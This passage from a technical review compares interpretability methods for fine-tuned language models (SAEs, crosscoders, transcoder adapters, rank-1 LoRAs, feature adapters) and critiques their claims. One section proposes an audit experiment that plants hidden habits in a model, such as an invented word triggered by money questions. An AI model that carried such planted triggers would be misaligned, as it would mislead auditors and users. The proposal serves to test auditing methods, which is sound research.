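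To find out which features changed, Chopra identified the main directions of change, nudged the original activations along each one, and recorded which latents turned on or off. The nudges affected many features unrelated to the task. After training on sentence pairs, code features were the largest group at layer 22, but they numbered only 4 out of 10.

Chopra also concludes that safety training changes early layers more than the other tasks do, because it flipped 30 features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. But these totals are an artefact of the method, which keeps the ten most frequently flipped features for each direction that disrupts unusually many latents. The 30 features at layer 7 reflect three directions that passed a statistical cut-off. After safety training, latent similarity was 0.898 at layer 7 and 0.707 at layer 22, which suggests that the later layer changed more, as it did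 for every other task.

### New concepts or new uses for old ones

If fine-tuning mostly reuses existing concepts, the original dictionary may be good enough. *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* (Lim, Choi et al., 2025) examines this in CLIP. Its sparse autoencoder, PatchSAE, has 49,152 latents and encodes each of an image's 196 patches separately, so it can show where a concept appears. The paper compares the original CLIP with versions adapted by MaPLe, which keeps the weights frozen and trains a few extra input tokens for the image and text networks.

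The active concepts changed only slightly. Lim and colleagues attribute most of the gain in accuracy to new links between existing concepts, such as "yellow" or "net", and the classes of the task. In their account, the model learns no new concepts during adaptation.

The experiment could hardly have detected new concepts, though, because its SAE came from the original network. A new concept would have ended up in the reconstruction error or in a mixture of old latents. MaPLe also adapts the model only mildly, and it trains tokens for the text network, whose output defines the classes, so one would expect it to produce new links. The result supports using the original SAE after light adaptation, but not necessarily for a model whose weights have all changed.

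A crosscoder avoids this bias by learning its dictionary from both models at once. It uses one set of latents $f_j$ for each token but gives each latent a separate decoder direction for each model:

$$\tilde{x}^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \tilde{x}^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B at layer 13. They showed that latents whose base direction has nearly zero length are often not specific to the chat model. The usual crosscoder penalises each latent by $f_j(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|)$, where $f_j$ is the latent's activation, and this can shrink a weak but real base direction to zero. The penalty also doesn't discourage duplicates. It is $2f_j$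 for one shared latent with two directions of length 1, and the total is the same for two latents that always fire together, one for each model. A concept that both models have can therefore appear as two latents, one labelled "new in chat" and the other "lost from base".

To detect such cases, Minder and colleagues scaled each supposedly chat-only latent to fit the base model's activations and measured how well it explained them. Most of the usual crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents failed this test. A crosscoder that limits the number of active latents instead of penalising their size largely avoided the problem, because a pair of duplicates uses up two of the limited places. Its chat-only latents respond to false claims by the user, questions about the model's own feelings, and several kinds of request that the model refuses.

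Minder and colleagues then added latents to the base model's activations and ran the rest of the chat model on the result. Adding all the latents removed 59 per cent of the difference from the chat model's predictions over whole answers, and 78 per cent over the first nine tokens they measured, so the dictionary captures much of how the chat model opens an answer. But over whole answers, transferring only the reconstruction error, which has no labels, worked slightly better than transferring the latents. The error therefore contained at least as much of the difference as the latents did, even though the dictionary was built to compare the two models.

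As Minder and colleagues acknowledge, a crosscoder also can't show whether a concept is new to the chat model or an old one that now fires in different places. It can find features that the original SAE lacked, but fine-tuning may not have created them.

### A dictionary of the change itself

Another option is to learn features only for what fine-tuning changed. Nathan Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) do this for MLPs in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*. They compared DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model it was fine-tuned from. The fine-tuned model learned to reason at length from a larger model's transcripts.

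A transcoder resembles an SAE, but instead of rebuilding its input, it predicts what an MLP will output. The adapter is a transcoder $T$ that runs beside the original MLP at each of the 28 layers and supplies what the original lacks:

$$\text{MLP}_{\text{base}}(x) + T(x) \approx \text{MLP}_{\text{tuned}}(x), \qquad T(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

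Each $T$ has 8,192 latents. All other parts, including attention, come from the tuned model and stay frozen. Hu and colleagues train the adapters to reproduce the tuned model's next-token predictions and hidden states, with a penalty that keeps most latents off. They also pass hidden states from one model through the remaining layers of the other and penalise any change in the prediction. This discourages one layer from making an error that a later layer repairs, which would make both layers' features misleading.

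The hybrid is the tuned model with the original MLPs and no adapters. It is a control that shows what the new attention weights can do alone. The table gives the share of tokens on which each model's most likely next token differs from the tuned model's.

| Model | Disagreement with the tuned model |
|---|---|
| Original model | 39.2% |
| Hybrid without adapters | 28.5% |
| Hybrid with sparsest adapter (L0 of 0.1 per layer) | 13.6% |
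| Hybrid with densest adapter (L0 of 10 per layer) | 9.2% |
| Hybrid with its MLPs fine-tuned freely | 8.5% |

The adapters typically recovered 50 to 90 per cent of the tuned model's accuracy gains on reasoning tests, and gave answers of about the same length. The free fine-tune fell short by a similar amount, so the sparse features probably don't cause the shortfall. Hu and colleagues suspect the cause is the training data, which came from a different reasoning model.

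An L0 of 0.1 means that fewer than three latents are active per token in the entire model, which seems very few for such a large improvement. Some of the improvement may come from $b_{\text{dec}}$, a constant vector that the adapter adds at every layer and that lists of features leave out. It is in effect a steering vector, and Hu and colleagues cite earlier work that elicited reasoning by training only such biases. Running the adapters with their biases alone would show how much of the improvement comes from the features.

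A language model classified a sample of 7,000 features from the adapter with an L0 of 1.4, based on the text that activates them. It judged 48 per cent to be general language features, 37 per cent to concern mathematics, science or code, and only 8.6 per cent to concern reasoning. Hu and colleagues suggest that reasoning training may have added more domain knowledge than reasoning skill. A count of features is poor evidence for this because some features affect the model's behaviour more than others. The transcripts were also full of technical content, so a feature that triggers a general habit of reasoning could easily be misclassified as a mathematics feature.

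Hu and colleagues' study of hesitation is much better evidence. Reasoning models often write "Wait" and reconsider. In one example, the model correctly finds that two numbers sum to 70, and its most likely next token is "Wait". The researchers traced the influences on that prediction and found mainly two groups of features. One group raises the probability of hesitation words. The other fires only on the formatting tokens around the prompt, which are the same in every conversation. No feature seemed to correspond to checking the answer or doubting it.

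They then searched the whole adapter for such features and selected 4,812 whose decoder directions promote "wait", "hmm", "but" or "alternatively", and 811 that fire at fixed positions in the prompt format. Together they are 2.4 per cent of the adapter's features. Removing them from the full adapter had large effects, as did adding only them to the hybrid.

| | Uses of "wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
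| Full adapter | 5.5 |
| Without hesitation-word features | 1.5 |
| Without either group | 0.5 |
| Hybrid without adapter features | near 0 |
| Hybrid with prompt-format features only | 0.2 |
| Hybrid with hesitation-word features only | 1.5 |
| Hybrid with both groups | 8.2 |

Predictably, the model produces "wait" less often without the features that promote the word. More informatively, the two groups together raise the rate far more than the sum of their separate effects, as expected from the traced influences. Changing even 50,000 random features had a smaller effect. Removing both groups shortened answers from 7,800 to 3,500 tokens on average. Accuracy held steady on three of four tests but fell from 26 to 20 per cent on the fourth, a hard mathematics competition.

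Hu and colleagues selected the hesitation-word features by their effect on the output. This avoids a recurring problem in the feature-adapter work, which is relying on labels that describe only what activates a feature. They also checked the finding in the tuned model by adding the selected features with their sign reversed. At half strength, this shortened answers with only a slight loss of accuracy, but at full strength it made the text incoherent. Ferrao and colleagues have no comparable evidence that their adapter's features matter in an ordinarily tuned model.

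The method can't explain changes to attention, and its results still take effort to read because an L0 of 1.4 per layer adds up to about 39 active features per token across all layers. By comparison, FSRL's 2B adapter changes 95 features, all at one layer.

### Reading a LoRA of rank one

A LoRA can also be made small enough to inspect directly. At rank 1, $BA$ is a single column times a single row, so the update to a weight matrix is

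$$BAx = b\,(a \cdot x),$$

where the number $a \cdot x$ says how strongly the adapter acts on a token and $b$ is the direction in which it acts. Rescaling $a$ and $b$ in opposite ways is now the only way to change them without changing the product, so their directions have a fixed meaning. At higher ranks they don't.

Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, trained a rank-1 adapter on seven matrices in each of the 64 layers of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, using 1,000 reasoning transcripts. The adapter gives 448 numbers to read at each token, one for each matrix. It recovered 73 to 90 per cent of the gain from full fine-tuning on three reasoning tests.

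Reading the numbers worked less well, as a language model judged only 22 per cent of them to have one clear meaning, about the same as for ordinary MLP neurons. When Ward and colleagues trained an SAE on all 448 numbers together, 62 per cent of its features met the same standard. So even a minimal LoRA seems to combine several concepts in each direction, and an SAE is still useful for separating them.

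They could not confirm that individual directions do what their descriptions suggest. Steering with a direction had no noticeable effect until they raised it above 50 times its normal strength, and then the model mostly wrote "Wait". Perhaps the directions work only in combination, in which case listing their separate meanings would explain little. Removing groups of components was more informative. Without the MLP parts, the model did worse than the untuned one on one of the three tests, while removing the attention parts did less harm. This fits Hu and colleagues' finding that the new attention weights produce little reasoning without the new MLPs.

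### A fixed list and the concept it lacks

Ferrao and colleagues argue that a fixed dictionary avoids the instability of model diffing. If two training runs use the same SAE, a latent such as 8619 has the same decoder direction in both, so a reader can compare what each run did to it. One well-labelled SAE can also serve many audits. Two transcoder adapters learn separate dictionaries, so a researcher has to match their features by direction or label before comparing them. A crosscoder trained on several tuned models at once would give them a shared list of features, but adding another model later would require retraining it.

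A fixed dictionary can't reveal a concept it lacks, as Ferrao and colleagues acknowledge. The omission is also hard to notice, because the adapter can approximate the missing concept by combining other features, and the list then shows their plausible labels instead. Something similar happened in the masking experiment, where the 2B model's tone changed without any edits to style features.

I would not expect argument alone to settle which problem is worse.

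Ferrao and colleagues therefore call for an experiment that compares how efficient FSRL and model diffing are and how well each finds features that emerge in training. The comparisons by Hu and colleagues and by Minder and colleagues can't replace that experiment because they don't include an adapter with a fixed dictionary.

A useful experiment would start from one model and one dataset with two planted habits. The SAE should have a clear feature for one habit, such as answering in French, and none for the other, such as using an invented word whenever a question mentions money. One team would train a feature adapter on the data. Another would fine-tune the model freely and train a crosscoder or transcoder adapter on the result. Readers who don't know the planted habits would then get one of the two feature lists and predict how the tuned model will answer new prompts. As a baseline that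 needs no SAE, a language model should make the same predictions by comparing answers from before and after training.

Each list has to be judged against the freely tuned model, because that is the model an auditor cares about. If readers of the fixed list mistake the invented word for an interest in finance, the fixed dictionary has misled them. The fixed list would still be a good first check for behaviour the dictionary already covers if its readers find the French habit as reliably as the other team does, in a fraction of the computing time.

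## What a feature adapter can express compared with LoRA

Comparing a feature adapter with free fine-tuning makes sense only if the adapter could in principle learn the same behaviour. Ferrao and colleagues argue that FSRL can. They prove that, in a simplified transformer, FSRL's edits near any single activation amount to a restricted kind of LoRA update, and they conclude that FSRL inherits the guarantees others have proved for LoRA. That conclusion doesn't follow, and the proof leaves out parts of the models they used.

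### The edit as a matrix

FSRL computes $z = W_a x + b_a$ and moves each entry $z_i$ towards zero by its threshold $\tau_i$, stopping at zero. If $x$ changes only slightly, the same $k$ latents stay outside their thresholds. Let $M$ be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each of those latents and 0 elsewhere, and let $s$ hold the signs of the entries of $z$. Without clipping, the residual edit is

$$\Delta = W_{\text{dec}}\,M\,(W_a x + b_a - s \odot \tau) = A\,x + c, \qquad A = W_{\text{dec}}\,M\,W_a,$$

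where $c$ collects the terms that don't involve $x$. A product of matrices can't have a higher rank than any of its factors, and $M$ has rank $k$, so the rank of $A$ is at most $\min(k, d)$.

Suppose the stream has two coordinates and the SAE has the decoder directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. The adapter steers only the third latent, with the weights $(1, -1)$, no bias and a threshold of 0.5. At $x = (3, 1)$, it computes $z_3 = 2$ and $v_3 = 1.5$, so the edit is $(0.9, 1.2)$. At this input, the matrix $A$ has the rows $(0.6, -0.6)$ and $(0.8, -0.8)$, which are multiples of each other, so its rank is 1. At $x = (1, 1)$, $z_3$ is zero, which is below the threshold, so $A$ is zero too.

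A later weight matrix $W$ that reads the edited vector computes

$$W(x + Ax + c) = (W + W\,W_{\text{dec}}\,M\,W_a)\,x + W c.$$

This is a LoRA-style change to $W$ plus a constant. The final 2B adapter outputs an average of 95 non-zero changes per token, so on a typical token its edit acts like a matrix of rank at most about 95 in a space of 2,304 dimensions. The 9B adapter outputs an average of 58 non-zero changes per token.

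Ferrao and colleagues prove this for an adapter without clipping, although their real one sets $f' = \text{ReLU}(f + v)$. The gap is easy to close. When the adapter pushes an active latent below zero, the latent changes by $-f_i$, and $f_i$ is itself a linear function of $x$ plus a constant for as long as the latent stays active. With clipping, the matrix becomes

$$A = W_{\text{dec}}\,(M_1 W_a - M_2 W_{\text{enc}}),$$

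where $M_1$ selects the latents that change by the full $v_i$ and $M_2$ selects the active latents that the adapter switches off. Proposals to lower latents that are already off drop out. The rank bound still holds, with $k$ now counting only the latents that actually change.

### Why LoRA's guarantee does not carry over

*The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation* (Zeng and Lee, 2023) proves that, under mild conditions, LoRA can make a frozen transformer exactly match any other transformer of the same size on every input, if the rank of the adapters is at least half the embedding size. For Gemma 2 2B, that means a rank of at least 1,152. The construction adapts the attention matrices in every block, the last feed-forward matrix and the output layer, and it also changes the feed-forward biases. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find these adapters.

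Ferrao and colleagues reason that because FSRL's updates are a subset of LoRA's, the theorem also applies to FSRL, with its "effective rank" in place of LoRA's rank. But a theorem that something exists in a large set doesn't guarantee that it exists in a subset. For example, there is a fraction halfway between 0 and 1, but no whole number. Being a subset would show only that FSRL can't do anything LoRA can't.

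Even that limit would hold for only one activation at a time, because LoRA's matrix is fixed and FSRL's changes with the input. FSRL is more flexible than LoRA in this respect. For example, in a stream with one coordinate, an adapter with weight 1, no bias, threshold 1 and decoder direction 1 adds nothing to the activations 0 and 1 but adds 1 to the activation 2. A fixed matrix plus a constant can't do this at the same point in the model, because if it adds nothing to 0 and 1, it adds nothing to any activation.

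A high effective rank doesn't by itself make Zeng and Lee's theorem apply to a feature adapter, because the theorem requires a single matrix of sufficient rank to be used for every token. Ferrao and colleagues define effective rank as the dimension of the space spanned by the weight changes over all inputs. An adapter that steers one latent in questions and another in answers can therefore have an effective rank of 2, although no token receives an edit of rank higher than 1.

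FSRL also has to use the same edit for all later weights. LoRA trains a separate pair of matrices for each weight matrix, so it can change which tokens attention selects without changing what it copies from them. With FSRL, the query matrix changes by $W_Q A$ and the value matrix by $W_V A$, so both changes depend on the same $A$. The adapter still has some room to affect one more than the other, because the two matrices respond to partly different directions.

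The proof also assumes a transformer without residual connections, as Zeng and Lee's does. In a real one, the edit travels along the stream past the next layer as well as through it. If $F$ stands for everything that layer computes, the stream afterwards is

$$x + \Delta + F(x + \Delta).$$

A LoRA inside the layer can change only what $F$ adds, so it would have to add $\Delta$ to the stream as well as reproduce $\Delta$'s effect on the layer. The proof doesn't show that it can. Gemma 2 also rescales the stream before each layer processes it, so the weights don't act on $x + \Delta$ directly. It therefore remains unproven that FSRL's edits are LoRA updates in the models that Ferrao and colleagues used, even for one activation at a time.

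Zeng and Lee show that, in a stack of $L$ linear layers, adapters of rank $R$ can together correct an error of rank $RL$. A single adapter is limited to its own rank and can't recover what earlier layers have discarded. They also prove that if a ReLU network has random weights, no tuning of the layers after the first can make it match even a one-layer target. For example, a ReLU turns both −1 and −2 into 0, so later layers can't distinguish them. Pretrained layers presumably preserve much more than random ones, so this result doesn't settle what an adapter at layer 12 can express.

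Ferrao and colleagues acknowledge part of this, noting that the adapter can't distinguish between inputs that produce the same activation at its layer, and that the theorem may require adapters at every layer in the worst case. They argue that FSRL's low preference loss shows one layer is enough in practice. But that loss only compares two given answers, so a low value doesn't establish the match on every input that the theorem guarantees. A model can also score well on it while writing badly, as both adapted models did.

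If the decoder directions span the stream, a feature adapter can still express any linear edit $Kx$, where $K$ has any rank, on activations of ordinary size. The proof doesn't require LoRA. We choose $W_a$ so that $W_{\text{dec}} W_a = K$, then give every latent a large positive bias, chosen so that the biases' contributions cancel in the sum. Every $v_i$ is then positive on these activations, so clipping never applies. Once the biases also make up for the thresholds, the edit is exactly $Kx$. Zeng and Lee use large biases in the same way to neutralise ReLUs.

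The pushes can cancel unless all the decoder directions lie on one side of some plane through the origin. Random directions are practically certain not to when there are well over twice as many of them as dimensions, as there are in both SAEs. Real decoder directions aren't random, but it would be surprising if they all lay on one side.

A feature adapter can make any linear change to the stream at its own layer, but the construction that achieves this alters all 65,536 latents on every token, too many for anyone to read. Changing only a few latents makes an adapter readable, but this sparsity is also the main limit on what the adapter can do. If it changes only 95 latents, for example, the rank of its change to the stream is at most 95.

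### Many feature lists for one edit

Writing an edit in labelled directions doesn't restrict it to meaningful changes. In the 2B model, finding latent changes that add up to a given edit means solving 2,304 equations with 65,536 unknowns. If any solution exists, there are infinitely many, and they differ along at least 63,232 independent directions.

With the three decoder directions from the example above, the edit $(0.6, 0.8)$ is the third direction alone, or 0.6 of the first plus 0.8 of the second. Any mixture of these two solutions also works:

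$$v = \bigl(0.6(1-t),\; 0.8(1-t),\; t\bigr)$$

| Latents used | Changes $v$ | Sum of sizes (L1) | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third only | (0, 0, 1) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| First and second | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| All three | (0.3, 0.4, 0.5) | 1.2 | 0.5 |

An L1 penalty favours the third latent alone, while a penalty on the sum of squares would favour the mixture of all three. The single latent and the mixture produce the same edit, so the designer's choice of penalty determines which explanation a reader sees.

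The choice also depends on the lengths of the decoder directions. If the third direction were half as long, the adapter would have to raise the corresponding latent by 2 instead of 1, and using the other two would incur a smaller L1 penalty.

Now suppose the latents stand for courtesy, numbered lists and business letters, in that order. The preference data rewards courtesy and, separately, numbered lists. On a token where both help, the description with the lowest sparsity penalty is "business letters up by 1", although nothing in the data concerns letters. The later layers receive the same vector under either description, so testing the model's output can't show which one is right.

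The lists do give different results when someone switches off part of the adapter. Switching off the numbered-list latent has no effect if the adapter used only the third latent, but removes most of the edit if the adapter used the first two. The loss that Ferrao and colleagues measured after switching off style latents therefore depends partly on which list training happened to produce.

If courtesy sometimes matters without lists, the edit on those tokens points along $(1, 0)$, which the third latent alone can't produce. A reader who looks at many tokens may see courtesy and lists rise separately on some, and business letters rise where one would expect both. That pattern is a reason to suspect that the business-letter latent is shorthand for the other two together. Averaging each latent's change over a whole dataset would hide it.

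The example exaggerates the problem in one respect, because any three directions in two dimensions are linearly dependent. If the 2B model's decoder directions were random, every set of up to 2,304 of them would be linearly independent. Two different lists for the same edit would then need at least 2,305 latents between them, so if one list had 95, any other list that produced exactly the same edit would need at least 2,210. The short list, which the L1 penalty favors, would very probably be the right one.

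A more serious concern is that an SAE may contain several latents with similar directions but different labels. If the edit consists of 95 equal, perpendicular contributions, replacing one latent with another whose direction has a cosine similarity of 0.9 to it changes the edit by less than 5 per cent of its length. The later layers may hardly respond to this change, but the reader sees a different label.

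The penalty also influences the edit itself. With the three directions above, an edit of length 1 has a penalty of 1 if it points along $(0.6, 0.8)$ but 1.4 if it points along $(-0.8, 0.6)$. Training therefore favours edits for which the SAE already has a direction, even if another edit would suit the data slightly better. At each token, FSRL uses one layer of weights and a threshold to approximate the list with the smallest penalty, rather than searching for it, so even the L1 preference is only roughly satisfied.

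To check how reliable a list of latents is, one could exclude the ten that contribute most to a trained adapter's edits and find the smallest combination of the remaining latents that rebuilds those edits. If the new combination is only slightly larger and its labels suggest a different interpretation, the original labels deserve little trust. One could also train two adapters from different random starts. If they made the same edits but had different lists, the difference would come from how the edits were described.

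### Parameters, memory and merging

Ferrao and colleagues call their adapter lightweight, but it is much larger than a typical LoRA.

| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates in the residual stream | 2,304 | 3,584 |
| Latents in the SAE used for FSRL | 65,536 | 16,384 |
| Trained parameters: one scale per latent | 65,536 | 16,384 |
| Trained parameters: rank-16 LoRA on attention | 6.4 million | 17.9 million |
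| Trained parameters: FSRL | 151 million | 59 million |

The LoRA figures assume the setup that Wang and colleagues appear to have used. For the 2B model, FSRL trains about 24 times as many parameters as the LoRA, equal to almost 6 per cent of the model's own count. FSRL's adapter for the larger model is smaller than the one for the 2B model because the larger model's SAE has only a quarter as many latents.

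The adapter does not have to be this large. Replacing $W_a$ with the product of two thin matrices of rank 16 would reduce the 2B adapter to about 1.1 million weights, plus a bias and a threshold for each latent. It could still change any latent, but the rank of $A$ before clipping would be at most 16. No one seems to have tried this.

Memory use during training depends only partly on the adapter's size. Much of LoRA's memory saving comes from not storing Adam's two running averages for the frozen weights. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues reduced memory use from 1.2 TB to 350 GB. For FSRL's 151 million parameters, the gradients and both averages would take about 1.8 GB at 32-bit precision, a small part of the 52 GB that Ferrao and colleagues report. Much of the rest probably holds intermediate results from the layers after the adapter, which are needed to compute gradients. With an adapter at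 layer 12, training doesn't have to store these results for the earlier layers, as it does with LoRA in every layer.

After training, LoRA can be merged into the model's weights, but FSRL can't, because its matrix changes from token to token. The SAE and the adapter have to run alongside the model, which for the 2B version adds about 453 million parameters in memory, or a sixth of the model's size. Using one scale per latent doesn't avoid this. The scales can be multiplied into the SAE's decoder, but the SAE still has to compute which latents are active.

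Extra steps also take time. Hu and colleagues found that an older kind of adapter, a small network inserted into each layer, increased GPT-2 medium's running time by 2 to 3 per cent for large batches of long texts but by 21 to 30 per cent for a single short text. FSRL intervenes at only one layer but uses far larger matrices, so its delay could be quite different.

Keeping the adapter separate lets an operator switch it off for one request, log its changes for another, and use different adapters for different users in the same batch. Hu and colleagues mention that using different adapters in one batch is difficult once a LoRA has been merged.

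### Which side of the update is readable

Near a given activation, each method's edit is a matrix applied to $x$, apart from a constant. The right-hand factors determine what the adapter responds to, and the left-hand factors determine what it writes:

$$\text{LoRA: } BA \qquad \text{FSRL: } W_{\text{dec}}\,M\,W_a \qquad \text{scales: } W_{\text{dec}}\,M\,(C - I)\,W_{\text{enc}}$$

The LoRA formula gives the change to one weight matrix. The other two give the residual edit, ignoring clipping. In the formula for scales, $M$ selects the active latents and $C$ is the diagonal matrix of learned scales. Training changes only $C$, so the encoder and decoder in the product remain those of the SAE. FSRL replaces the encoder with trained weights that have no labels.

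When an edit scales a latent, the latent's label therefore describes both when the edit occurs and what effect it has, whereas with FSRL the label describes only the effect.

| Design | What training changes | Does the edit depend on the input? | Readable side | Can it be merged into the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | two thin matrices per weight matrix | yes, through a fixed matrix | neither | yes |
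| LoRA started from SAE directions (Wang and colleagues) | the same two matrices | yes, through a fixed matrix | output, as far as $B$ stays near its start | yes |
| Scales (Khoriaty's ISaeRFT; with offsets in *Sparse Autoencoders for a More Interpretable RLHF*) | one or two numbers per latent | yes, through the latents | both | no |
| YaPO | one offset per latent | only through clipping | output; there is no learned trigger | no |
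| FSRL (Ferrao and colleagues) | a row of weights, a bias and a threshold per latent | yes, through unlabelled weights | output | no |
| DSPA | nothing; it computes a table from preference pairs | yes, through prompt features | both | no |
| SAE-FT | the image network and classifier | yes | neither; readers compare features before and after | already in the weights |
| Transcoder adapter | a new encoder and decoder beside each MLP | yes, through new latents | both, once the new latents have labels | no |

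## Reconstruction error and how adapters deal with it

A feature adapter needs an SAE in the running model, and no SAE reconstructs activations exactly. Researchers measure the effect of this error by replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstructions and checking how much the model's prediction loss rises. *Sparse Autoencoders for a More Interpretable RLHF* reports this increase for the output of an early MLP in Pythia 6.9B, and Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* reports it for a Gemma Scope SAE on the residual stream.

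| Prediction loss | Pythia 6.9B, one MLP's output | Gemma 2 2B, residual stream at layer 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 3.193 | 2.94 |
| SAE reconstructions | 3.201 | 3.05 |
| Activations removed | 3.227 | 12.44 |
| Share of the gap recovered | 76% | 99% |

The Gemma SAE has the better percentage, but it raises the loss by 0.11, about 14 times as much as the Pythia SAE does. The percentage depends on how badly the model does without the activations. Removing this one MLP barely hurts Pythia, while removing Gemma's residual stream discards the output of all earlier layers and leaves the model assigning roughly equal probability to each of its 256,000 or so tokens. Compared with this poor baseline, nearly any SAE scores well. Two studies of Qwen3-8B illustrate this, with scores of 0.989 in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) and 0.991 to 0.993 in *Size Doesn't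 Matter* (2026).

A small rise in loss can still reduce a model's ability considerably. When Chen and colleagues inserted one SAE, MMLU accuracy fell from 49.3 to 44.2 per cent in Gemma 2 2B and from 70.0 to 64.2 per cent in the 9B model. The 2B model lost about a fifth of its advantage over guessing. The 27B model lost only 1.2 points.

Newer SAEs still reconstruct activations imperfectly. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) report in *Gemma Scope 2* that, among Google's SAEs for the Gemma 3 models, those on the residual stream raise the loss more than those on MLP or attention outputs, even though all three leave similar shares of the variance unexplained. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) reports a reconstruction error of about 14 per cent for the SAEs it used on two Gemma 3 models and 34 per cent on Qwen3-8B.

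Even these figures may overstate how well SAEs reconstruct activations. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that a few huge activation values can put most of the variance along a single direction. Suppose that direction has a variance of 99 and everything else has a total variance of 1. An SAE that reconstructs the large direction perfectly and half of the rest explains 99.5 per cent of the variance, yet misses half of what distinguishes one ordinary token from another. Their SAEs for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but left 33 per cent unexplained outside the dominant direction. For Gemma Scope 2, they find that the unexplained share is about 2.1 times as large outside that direction as overall. If the 14 per cent above is a share of variance and the same factor applies, the SAEs miss nearly 30 per cent of the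 variance outside the dominant direction.

Inserting an SAE can also lower the loss, as it did for the MIT students' smaller model. *DLM-Scope* (2026) reports this for some layers of diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in masked tokens. *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports it for its own SAEs, which recovered 103 per cent of the gap with 64 active latents. A lower loss doesn't mean that the SAE preserved the model's behaviour, since better predictions on some tokens can hide worse ones on others. KL divergence measures how far the new predictions are from the original ones. It is never negative, so changes on different tokens can't cancel out. An adapter's designer should report the KL divergence for the model with the SAE inserted and no edits made.

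### Why errors build up across layers

An adapter that works at several layers needs an SAE at each of them. Let $\delta$ be the difference that earlier SAEs have made to the residual stream. When the stream reaches the next SAE, the difference is roughly

$$\delta_{\text{next}} \approx J\,\delta + \varepsilon,$$

where $J$ describes how the layers in between respond to a small change, and $\varepsilon$ is the new SAE's own error. The stream carries old errors forward, so they don't disappear unless a later layer happens to cancel them. Suppose every SAE adds an error of length 1, all in the same direction, and the layers in between stretch it by half. After three SAEs the total is $1$, then $2.5$, then $4.75$. In practice $\varepsilon$ may grow too, because each SAE now receives activations unlike those it trained on.

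Chen and colleagues measured a loss of 3.55 in Llama 3.1 8B with three SAEs and almost 10 with five. The second figure is worse than the loss of a model that ignores context and predicts each token by its overall frequency. With seven SAEs at a different set of layers, the loss was 7.83, so the choice of layers matters as well as the number of SAEs. The MIT students had already concluded that performance dropped too far with more than one SAE.

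### Adjusting the model or the SAE

Chen and colleagues reduce the damage by adapting the model to the SAE. They freeze both, add LoRA matrices to the attention and MLP layers, and train these so that the model with the SAE makes the same predictions as the original model without it:

$$\min_{A,\,B}\; \text{KL}\bigl(\hat{y},\, y\bigr)$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the prediction with the SAE and $y$ is the original prediction. With a JumpReLU SAE, they adapt only the layers after the SAE, because LoRAs in earlier layers could change how many latents are active.

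Training the adapters on 15 million tokens closed 30 to 55 per cent of the loss gap. With the researchers' own SAE on Gemma 2 2B, adapter training reached a loss of 2.60 in 12 hours, compared with 37 hours for end-to-end training, in which the SAE itself learns to preserve the model's output. With seven SAEs in Llama, the loss fell from 7.83 to 2.78. But the loss rose on 37 per cent of tokens, and Gemma 2 2B regained only 1.6 of the 5.1 points it had lost on MMLU.

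The LoRA makes a readable adapter harder to achieve because it is itself a weight change that nobody has interpreted. It may also change what the latents do. Suppose the SAE has a latent for politeness but none for formality, and the two usually occur together. The LoRA can reduce the loss by making later layers use politeness as a sign of formality. A feature adapter trained afterwards that raises the politeness latent will then also make the text more formal. The label still describes when the latent fires, but the LoRA has changed its effect. Chen and colleagues found that steering with four latents worked slightly better in the adapted model, which is encouraging, but they measured only the likelihood the model assigned to texts on the intended topic and on unrelated ones.

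In March 2025, Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, proposed adjusting the SAE instead. The SAE trains in the usual way until the last 25 million tokens, when the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\text{KL}\bigr), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2}{\text{KL}}.$$

Scaling by $\alpha$ gives both terms the same size, so the reconstruction loss stays in proportion to any sparsity penalty. The gradient treats $\alpha$ as a constant. The extra stage takes 0.5 to 10 per cent of a typical training budget and closes 20 to 50 per cent of the loss gap. In Karvonen's tests it took about half as long as end-to-end training on the same data and usually did as well or better, except with only 20 active latents. It also did slightly better than LoRA on all layers. McDougall and colleagues used a version of it for a few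 of the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs.

Karvonen's method leaves the language model unchanged, which makes it the better choice for most interpretability work. It does change the SAE's encoder and decoder, so feature labels made before the last stage of training need checking. Results on tests of feature quality were mixed. For ReLU SAEs, single latents matched known concepts better, but removing selected latents did less to rid a classifier of a spurious association.

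Karvonen also found that LoRA on the model, fine-tuning of the SAE and small linear corrections each reduced the loss, but combining them reduced it little further. A rank-2 change to the SAE gave more than half the benefit of full fine-tuning. Part of the error must therefore be very easy to correct, and an adapter that runs on reconstructions would probably learn to correct it, whatever its task. One could find out which feature changes come from this correction by training the same adapter to imitate the original model on ordinary text, then comparing its changes with those from the task.

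Delisle and Tan address this by removing the dominant direction before the activation enters the SAE and adding it back afterwards. Inserting the resulting SAE did up to 44 per cent less damage to the model. The error outside the dominant direction fell by 33.9 per cent in Qwen 2.5 7B, but by less than 5 per cent in the other models they tested.

### Training through an SAE and then removing it

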